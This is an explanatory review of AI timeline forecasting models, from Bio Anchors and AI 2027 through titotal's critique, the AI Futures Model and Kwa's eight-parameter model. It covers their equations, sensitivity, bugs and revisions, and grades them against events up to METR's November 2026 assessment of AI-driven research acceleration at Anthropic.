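The most damaging criticism of the model came from titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal pointed out that the date when the curve reaches an infinite horizon doesn't depend on the present horizon or the required one. Even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and the milestone required a trillion years, the curve would still put the superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tried something similar in the published code, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely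 date was still in mid-2026 and the median was 2035, even though the full simulation also includes runs with slower growth.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that this test misuses the curve. It says that doublings get easier because AI becomes more capable, not because time passes, so anyone who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to complete its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

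This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't help with a more realistic error. Suppose METR's tasks are so tidy that horizons on ordinary paid work are 100 times shorter, while still doubling every 4.5 months. There would be no reason to lengthen the doubling time, because the data show 4.5 months. Correcting this 100-fold error about present ability would cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 9 seconds, but it would delay Jurkovic's threshold by only about eight months on the superexponential curve and two and a half years on the exponential one.

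The date is sensitive to the doubling time, T, and to a. The model's 80% range for T was 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite horizon 25 to 90 months away. Halving a to 5% also moves it to 90 months. Yet the original model fixed a at 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland added uncertainty about a in an update soon afterwards.

### Why should doublings get easier?

The main argument is that AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be long enough for people to do better. If such AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. A second argument is that long projects depend mainly on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long project to another, whereas short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge that AI has to acquire piece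 by piece.

titotal doubts both arguments. An amateur with tutorials can often get through a week-long job, while a year-long one may need years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Even an AI that could do thousand-year tasks wouldn't have an infinite horizon. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The AI Futures Project measures a task by how long people take over it, so an AI needs only to match people at every length, and there can still be problems too hard for either.

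The argument from infinite horizons is sound, but it shows only that the curve eventually bends upward. The forecast depends on the curve bending between 15 minutes and a few months or years. Lifland tried to estimate the bend in that range from his own experience of coding projects, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. When he compared the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks, he estimated that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. Comparing weeks with years gave 30%. He didn't consider this strong evidence, but there was little other evidence available.

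METR's data couldn't show which curve was right. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the eleven data points and found that they fit almost equally well, though one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other predicted a horizon of a few months at that date. Six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about the data, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The authors said they liked this part of the critique and agreed with it.

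### Errors in the extra machinery

Some of the critique concerned plain mistakes. The model assumed that AI was speeding up research by a factor of about 1.1 in 2025 and would speed it up several-fold by the time of the superhuman coder. The same formula gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down. Jurkovic estimated that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% since 2022.

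The forecasters traced this to a bug. They had meant to interpolate the multiplier minus one, but the code interpolated the multiplier itself. With a multiplier of 1.1x at the start and 8.5x at the end, the code gave 3.06x at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87x. Fixing the bug made the median nine months later. The forecasters also made changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of their own. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

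A bug this large matters for the dispute over simple models because it was in a part added for realism. The AI Futures Project conceded that checking the model against the past before publication would have exposed the bug.

The authors preferred their other method, which relies less on the superexponential curve. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and then adds time for further gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. titotal found no trace in the code of the curve that the authors had fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had used their own judgment to set the dates for that step, which had looked like the most statistical one, and they also estimated the later gaps directly. The authors replied that the fitted curve had informed their dates and that their write-up showed the adjustment, though not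 clearly enough.

They argued that without the extra parameters they would have to adjust for the missing factors by intuition, and that writing the adjustments down lets other people examine them. As with Bio Anchors, this openness helped critics find a mistake. But a more detailed forecast isn't necessarily more accurate, and for several months this one was less accurate by the forecasters' own standards.

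### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the project released in December 2025, replaced both methods. It simulates a leading AI company and has 33 parameters. Its main milestones are the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. The model tracks two kinds of skill, coding and research taste. Research taste means judgment in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

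At each step, effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. People and AI supply coding labour, which combines with compute to determine how many experiments the company can run. Adding coders helps less and less if there isn't enough compute for their experiments. Research taste multiplies the value of those experiments, the resulting research improves software efficiency, and better software raises effective compute again. After the Automated Coder arrives, taste becomes the main driver, because compute already limits the benefit of extra coding labour.

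Much of this structure affects what happens after the Automated Coder. The December model still estimated when that milestone arrives by extending METR's time horizons to a required length, as *AI 2027* had. It also kept the same superexponential curve, which it now described with a "doubling difficulty growth factor", d. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the previous one. If d is 1, growth is exponential, and the earlier model's 10% reduction corresponds to a d of 0.9. Lifland's median for d was 0.92.

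A calculation with only four inputs shows how much the result depends on d. It assumes a present horizon of one hour, a doubling time of 5.5 months and steady growth in effective compute. It uses two values for the required horizon, Kokotajlo's median at the time (three years of human work) and Lifland's (125 years).

| Difficulty factor d | Wait for a 3-year horizon | Wait for a 125-year horizon |
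|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 5.8 years | 8.2 years |
| 0.95 | 4.4 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.92 | 3.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.85 | 2.7 years | 2.9 years |

When d is 0.85, it makes almost no difference whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three years or 125. When d is 1, the same difference moves the arrival date by about two and a half years. The range is much wider in the full model. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who studied the model closely, reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing d alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The latest dates are partly due to the model having growth in compute and staff slow down, so doublings that haven't happened by the early 2030s take longer.

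titotal had found the same weakness in the earlier model. The new one at least treats d as uncertain, and its developers are open about the problem. Kokotajlo found that switching his own forecast to exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. But no measurement shows whether d is 0.92 or 1, and neither value conflicts badly with the data.

The other important inputs for the Automated Coder are the present doubling time and the required horizon. Kokotajlo changed both in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one. In the four-input calculation, with d at 0.92, these changes cut the wait from 45 months to 30. His actual median moved by about a year and a half, so the calculation reproduces most of the revision.

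The other parameters still affect the forecast. With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder almost five years later than the old one, in December 2031 instead of January 2027. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI-assisted research, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns. It attributes one year each to treating experiment compute as a separate input, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and new parameter estimates. Changes to the structure therefore moved the date by several years. An analysis of one finished model wouldn't reveal this, because varying a parameter can't show the effect of a process that the model leaves out.

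### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa thought the relation between time horizon and automation was too poorly understood to rest a forecast on. In February 2026 he published a much smaller model that leaves time horizons out and asks when AI will do 99% of the work of AI research and development. He spent about 15 hours on it. It has two equations:

**dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)**

**f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))**

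| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency, the accumulated gain from better algorithms | Growing 5x a year in January 2026 |
| C | Compute | Growing 2.6x a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| L | Human research labour | Doubling yearly until 2029, then growing 10% a year |
| f | Share of research tasks that AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| α, ζ | Responsiveness of research output to labour (α) and to compute (ζ) | Sum of 0.8 to 1, of which α is 12% to 35% |
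| β | How quickly further software improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| v | How quickly rising effective compute leads to automation | 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from the present value of f |

The first equation gives the speed at which software improves (dS/dt). People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so the same staff can concentrate on a fraction 1 − f of the work. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and if it does 99%, each gets 100 times as many. Research output rises much less because α is small. With α at 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour per task raises output only about 2.5 times. The term C^ζ represents the contribution of compute.

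The last term, S^(1−β), accounts for diminishing returns. To keep software improving at 5x a year, research output must grow by a factor of 5^β a year, which is 1.6x if β is 0.3 and 5x if β is 1. With middling values for α and ζ, the assumed growth in staff and compute raises research output by about 2.2x a year. Automation has to make up any shortfall, or software progress slows.

The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into the share of tasks that are automated. Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The share is one half when effective compute equals E. Multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v) from there raises the share to 73%. That factor is about 4.5 at the fast end of Kwa's range for 1/v and about 67 at the slow end.

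Kwa deliberately makes three conservative assumptions: that software doesn't become superexponentially easier to improve, that AI never automates all the work (in the AI Futures Model, coding automation can reach 100%), and that extra effort on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of people on the others, so the unautomated tasks always limit the pace. Multiplying the contributions of labour and compute is a less conservative choice, because unlimited compute would then give unlimited progress even with a fixed staff, which the AI Futures Project considers implausible.

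Kwa drew parameters at random from his ranges and got a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. In most runs, research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. He concluded that AI would become extremely powerful on existing trends even without superexponential growth.

The result is easy to approximate by hand. If automation starts at 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range, and 1/v is 2.85, reaching 99% on the logistic curve requires about two million times more effective compute. At the initial growth rate of 13x a year (5x from software and 2.6x from compute), that takes 5.7 years and gives a date in late 2031. The complete model gives a somewhat later date because growth in compute slows. The model is therefore close to the simple one from the start of this reference, which divides a compute gap by a growth rate, except that v and the present share of automation determine the size of the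 gap.

The same arithmetic explains Kwa's sensitivity analysis, in which β and v had by far the largest effects. Moving 1/v from one end of its range to the other shifts the hand-calculated date from the end of 2028 to the spring of 2034, while the whole range for present automation shifts it by just over a year. β determines whether the growth rate is sustained. Setting it to 0.9 moves the complete model's median to 2034, and the median stays before 2036 unless 1/v exceeds about 3.6, which is within the range of 2.1 to 4.2 favoured by Kwa's colleague David Rein. Someone who extended the model found that stronger bottlenecks between tasks added perhaps two years, whereas the shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute mattered a great deal.

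### Did Kwa remove the uncertainty or only leave it out?

Lifland told Kwa that the model's probability of 99% automation before 2040 seemed implausibly high. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. The model's range of outcomes is narrow partly because he drew the parameters almost independently, so few runs combine slow automation with steep diminishing returns, and partly because every run uses the same logistic curve and the same forecasts of staff and compute.

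A commenter raised the related objection that Kwa had presented the AI Futures Model's range of 2028 to 2049 as a defect, when a wide range is correct if nobody knows the answer. Kwa replied that much of that uncertainty came from using time horizons as an intermediate step, and that estimating automation or coding uplift directly would avoid it. Lifland doubted that the existing evidence on uplift was good enough to narrow the range much, though both thought the evidence might be good enough by the end of 2026. Lifland had the better case on the evidence available in February, since Kwa had no measurement of v and described his own parameter values as "basically educated guesses".

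Kwa thinks a backtest of the model probably isn't feasible, because its main effect is AI automating AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025. As a partial check, he suggested that if AI did at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, automation is already rising fast enough to count against the latest dates. But both percentages are estimates, and two points can't show whether the later stages of automation will be as easy as the early ones. Past data can test the model's forecasts of compute and software, which Bio Anchors also had, but not the automation curve that distinguishes Kwa's model.

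### Three inputs

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had also made coding uplift its preferred measure. Its reasons, according to Lifland and colleagues, were that nobody could say what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does, and that disagreement about superexponential growth led to vastly different dates. Their three-input model, described near the start of this reference, avoids both problems. Its formula is:

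**months to wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))**

Kokotajlo's medians (2x now, 20x for an Automated Coder and a five-month doubling time) give 4.25 doublings and a date of May 2028.

Each input combines some data with a lot of judgment. For present uplift, a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The geometric mean in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff was 4x. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo settled on 2x.

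The doubling time is based on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, this means uplift minus one doubled every two months. But the newer figure was for Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt. The two survey figures also don't measure quite the same thing. According to a footnote in the same AI Futures Project post, the 1.25x was a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey.

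The next table keeps the required uplift at 20x and varies the other two inputs within the values that the authors discuss.

| Present uplift | Arrival if doubling takes 5 months | Arrival if doubling takes 3.5 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.2x (top of METR's range) | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 1.7x (Greenblatt) | August 2028 | January 2028 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x (Anthropic survey) | September 2027 | May 2027 |

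The dates span two years, a much narrower range than 2028 to 2049. The narrower range is an advantage of using uplift, but it also reflects how close the milestone is on these numbers.

A more basic difficulty with the required uplift is that uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, whereas an Automated Coder has to work without people. A reader of the post objected that no speedup, however large, shows that AI could manage alone. In Kwa's equations, a 20x speedup corresponds to AI doing 95% of the tasks, and if people are indispensable for the remaining 5%, a company that dismissed them would get nothing done. The full AI Futures Model assumes that automation will reach 100% at some point, on the grounds that this is more realistic than a permanent need for people. That may well be right, but the 20x figure depends on that assumption, not on the uplift data.

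### How the simple and full models compare

Lifland and colleagues report that the three-input model and the full 33-input model, with uplift as its guide, give similar dates for the Automated Coder. The full model calculates the required uplift, about 32x in the median case, instead of taking it as an input. It also lets the doubling time shorten as automation approaches 100% and allows for changes in the growth of compute and staff. The results are still similar because these refinements partly offset one another and uplift grows almost exponentially until the milestone is close.

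The forecasts depend more on the forecaster than on the model. After adjusting for factors outside the model, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, six months before the date from his three inputs. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030, although all three used the same software. Their upper ends differed far more, with Kokotajlo giving a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030 and Lifland by October 2070. All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

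The project combined uplift with two other ways of setting the requirement. One was the older method based on time horizons. The other used revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The authors extended this relation to the revenue they expected a leading company to have when it achieves an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold annual growth.

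With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date. He wrote that they had done so "independently", since he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head. The agreement made him slightly more confident in the forecast. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that its members may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. It says they tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters.

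Avoiding the results removes only some of the dependence. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 can probably tell, without any arithmetic, whether a required revenue or time horizon feels about two years away. The methods also share most of the calculation. Each supplies the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and the same model converts this into a date using the same forecasts of compute, staff and research returns. An error in those forecasts would move all three dates together.

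The agreement is still some evidence for the forecast, because time horizon, uplift and revenue are different quantities, and if one of them had implied 2045, Kokotajlo would have had to explain why. But the uplift method alone can give any date from spring 2027 to spring 2029 with inputs its authors take seriously, so close agreement between central guesses mainly shows that one person's guesses are consistent. Agreement would be stronger evidence if separate groups had set the thresholds without knowing each other's forecasts.

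Kokotajlo counted a fourth method as agreeing with the other three. If events continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The method takes its endpoint from a scenario he helped write, so although it can correct his earlier estimate of the pace, it isn't independent evidence that events will reach that endpoint.

In November 2026, the project again compared simple extrapolations with the full model, this time for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated research taste linearly and got July or September 2027, depending on how they treated parameter uncertainty. Other simple methods gave dates up to mid-2028. Among the runs of the full model that matched METR's latest estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress, the median was February 2027. The full model gave an earlier date partly because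 it allowed for further automation and partly because the selected runs usually started with better research taste, which Lifland and colleagues had to infer.

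## How the timeline models fared against events from 2020 to 2026

Bio Anchors has the longest track record of the timeline models. In it, Cotra forecast spending and hardware well but badly underestimated algorithmic progress.

### Where Bio Anchors and Davidson's model went wrong

In 2025 John Crox graded Davidson's model against Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 and Epoch's projections for the next few years. Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten applies most of Crox's findings to Cotra's Bio Anchors as well. Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly compute would get cheaper, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Both left out changes in the length of training runs, which also affect how much compute goes into training a model.

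The timeline models' large error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3x a year. Epoch AI's figure was 3x. By that figure, effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of the projected 3.6x. Over five years, those rates compound to increases of about 140,000-fold and 600-fold, respectively.

Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap at a constant rate. It is only an illustration based on rounded figures. The 2.8x for compute is the forecasters' 3.6x divided by 1.3.

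| Inputs | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As Cotra and Davidson assumed | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x | 21.6 |
| Only compute corrected | 3.6x | 1.3x | 4.6x | 18.0 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8x | 3x | 8.3x | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 3.6x | 3x | 10.7x | 11.7 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years of error, while correcting only the figure for compute removes less than four. In Bio Anchors itself, growth slows to about 2.5x a year after 2025, which is one reason its median was 2052 rather than the early 2040s.

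Cotra had lowered her estimate of algorithmic progress, but that explains less than a third of the error in the rate. The study of image classifiers she relied on found a halving time of 16 months, or 1.7x a year, and using that figure unadjusted would still have left a wait of about 18 years. Her other sources gave rates that were at most slightly higher, well short of 3x. Software for a standard set of optimisation problems had improved by about 1.9x a year over two decades, and Christiano's reading of a 2013 study of six fields gave 1.3x to 1.9x.

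According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030, which Alexander thinks fits what forecasters now expect. This agreement is encouraging for the model's structure, but it is weaker evidence than agreement with events would be, partly because the forecasters of 2026 have seen the same growth in compute and algorithms that Crox used.

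Six years of data have corrected Cotra's growth rate, but they can't yet show which of her six anchors was right, if any. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. With effective compute growing 10.7x a year since then, the largest training runs of 2026 would be equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the median of the lifetime anchor, to which she gave only 5% weight, and far below the medians of the other five. On the same trend, effective compute would reach the short-horizon median around 2029 and the medium-horizon median around 2031.

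Alexander thinks METR's time horizons help narrow down the horizon length in Cotra's model. AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and it isn't AGI, so he considers the shortest horizon ruled out. He also doubts that AGI needs horizons of years, because organisations split most long projects into shorter jobs. But Cotra's horizons describe training, while METR's describe finished models, so inferring one from the other is unreliable.

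### How fast do algorithms improve?

The corrected date of 2030 depends on algorithmic progress of 3x a year, a figure that is still disputed. Recent estimates range from about 3x to about 60x, and Epoch AI's best guess has risen to around 10x since Crox used its numbers.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Some calculate how much less compute is needed to match an old result. A developer who matches an older model can also learn from it, for instance by training on its output, so the compute needed to catch up can fall faster than the compute needed to build something new. Researchers also differ on whether to count better training data as an algorithmic improvement.

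The projected date depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. With compute growing 3.6x a year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 11.7 years if algorithms improve 3x a year, 7.7 years at 10x and 5.1 years at 60x. Counting from 2020, the 60x rate would have closed the gap in 2025. Since AGI didn't arrive then, either the gap is wider than twelve orders of magnitude or the 60x estimate describes something other than progress towards AGI.

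A forecaster who takes a growth rate from one study and a threshold from another therefore has to check that both refer to the same kind of progress. Alexander concluded that fixing one number nearly repairs Bio Anchors, which is correct if the number is 3x. At 10x, the same fix gives a date in late 2027. That would have looked like an overcorrection when he was writing in February 2026, but less so by November.

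Both early models also assumed fairly steady improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight and accelerating trends to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each trend predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A single average rate since 2020 would not show this change.

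### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contained dated predictions about benchmarks, money and computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their own predictions within a year. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. In February 2026 they published an overall figure of about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that figure depends on the method of averaging. Averages by category of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, whereas the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they considered less central than capability.

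Benchmark scores rose more slowly than the scenario predicted. It had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. AI's contribution to software research was also behind the scenario, mainly because the estimate of its starting contribution had been lowered. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months after companies in the scenario did.

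OpenAI's annualised revenue did better, reaching about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. Compute was also mostly on pace, although the authors doubted that anyone had completed a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

The forecast for time horizons could count as a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. Comparing with the published curve is the fairer way to grade what readers saw in 2025, though the central run is more relevant to whether the underlying model was any good.

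Most of the qualitative predictions held up, but some were easy. The authors concede that a long passage about training AI to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. They were wrong about how close the race between companies would be. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they judged the real lead to be two months at most.

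In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace, depending on which metrics it used and how it averaged them. The two grades aren't directly comparable because the project had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had done badly, and its late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly done well. AI's contribution to research still lagged far behind the other measures. The largest miss was public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. The scenario had also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hadn't happened.

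Progress at somewhat below 100% of the pace in *AI 2027* doesn't discredit its authors, who have said that the scenario was faster than their median forecasts when they published it. A more serious objection is that most of these measures reveal little about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in *AI 2027* were 111 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times longer than Google's. Task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark were also too long, by factors of 33 and 41.

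If the 111-fold gap stayed constant, AI would remain just under seven doublings behind the forecasts, or about two and a half years at 4.5 months per doubling. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026. That would be worse for the models, because their growth rate would be wrong as well as their starting point, although four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

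### How the authors' dates moved

The *AI 2027* forecasts have changed several times, and the changes are easy to misread because the milestone changed too. In April 2025 the milestone was a superhuman coder, which is slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder that replaced it in December. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030. He chose a later date than his model gave to allow for mistakes he hadn't found, and was later glad he had. The next table starts in December 2025.

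| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | After 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

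They moved their dates later during 2025, when progress seemed slower than in the scenario, and earlier throughout 2026. In April the AI Futures Project cited METR's revised measurements, which showed faster growth, and new models that continued the trend. Lifland shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, a slightly smaller change than Kokotajlo's. They were also impressed by sales of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which had passed $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They revised their dates again in August, when they switched from time horizons to coding uplift.

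Forecasters who respond to evidence will revise often, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. These revisions have at least gone in both directions. The size of the last one is harder to defend. In August Lifland gave a median of January 2030 for an Automated Coder. Less than three months later he thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, would probably arrive by the end of 2027.

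### The November 2026 surprise

The largest single reason for that revision was METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

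The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

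METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

Lifland and colleagues took these figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. If the overall rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's own effect is 1.7x when the contributions multiply or 1.8x when they add. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by an overall rate near 1.3x or 3x, for which the same calculation gives an AI effect of about 1.2x or 2.5x, respectively.

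Kokotajlo's August forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. The estimate also put AI's effect on progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although reality had lagged the scenario on most other measures. In the scenario, AI was speeding up software research by 1.9x at the end of 2026. A 1.7x speedup of all progress implies a larger speedup of software research than that, because overall progress also comes from growth in compute, which AI isn't yet accelerating. With growth of 3x for algorithms and 3.6x for compute, software research would have to be going about 2.5 times as fast.

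The authors considered wrong parameter values and processes missing from the model as possible explanations for the miss. They described their analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. In August, before the surprise, Halstead had pointed out that the model's data on compute and staff dated from the previous December. He expected more investment than those data implied and mentioned rumours of unused gains in basic training that could push progress in 2026 above the trend. Either might account for some of the miss, but neither would explain a speedup caused by AI.

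Some of the relevant evidence was also private. In August, Brinsa reports, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The report's confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Outside forecasters were estimating a speedup that Anthropic had already tried to measure.

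### From a faster pace to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
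| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software can keep improving itself without more hardware | During 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |

The second method gives December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI was doing little of the research a year earlier and the whole speedup has happened since. The full model's median moves later than February if its runs must also show a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, because that rules out many runs in which AI's effect was growing very quickly.

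February 2027 deserves less weight than the other dates. When a noisy measurement falls in a range that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the result is evidence against both the model and the measurement. Keeping only the runs that match the measurement largely assumes the measurement is correct, and it bases the forecast on a small and unusual part of the original distribution.

The straight-line extrapolation is more robust because it assumes only that the past year's pace continues, with no further speedup from AI, and it still gives a date in the second half of 2027. But its starting level of research taste is inferred. Most of the other methods also depend heavily on the same company's results over the same year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among that many independent methods would be.

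Self-reported uplift is especially unreliable. Brinsa writes that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If uplift starts at 12x and doubles every five months, the project's three-input model gives a wait of only four months for an Automated Coder, which it sets at 20x. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It estimated that the company was actually improving at around twice the old rate, since researchers who work faster can still spend time waiting for a training run or trying ideas that fail.

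### Is AI causing the acceleration?

If something other than coding agents made Anthropic faster, the company might keep its new pace without speeding up further. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had earlier criticised Bio Anchors' assumptions about hardware, argued for such an explanation in a thread called *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR published its findings. OpenAI's models had started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up then, but did so by about the same factor in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for the first speedup, because they weren't good enough in 2024. Nostalgebraist therefore asked why the second shouldn't also be due to large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic would have adopted later.

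Some of METR's own results fit this account. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9x to 1.4x. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic had also been improving rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

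METR already accepted that factors other than AI were important in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what has sustained the faster pace since. Its 80% estimate draws on interviews and internal evidence as well as the trend in scores, and a similar curve at OpenAI doesn't refute that evidence. Outsiders can't examine much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

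Even the public scores can be interpreted in more than one way. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that the data fitted quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump with no lasting change in growth, but this version includes both a jump and faster growth afterward. Extending a trend fitted through a one-time jump would overstate future progress.

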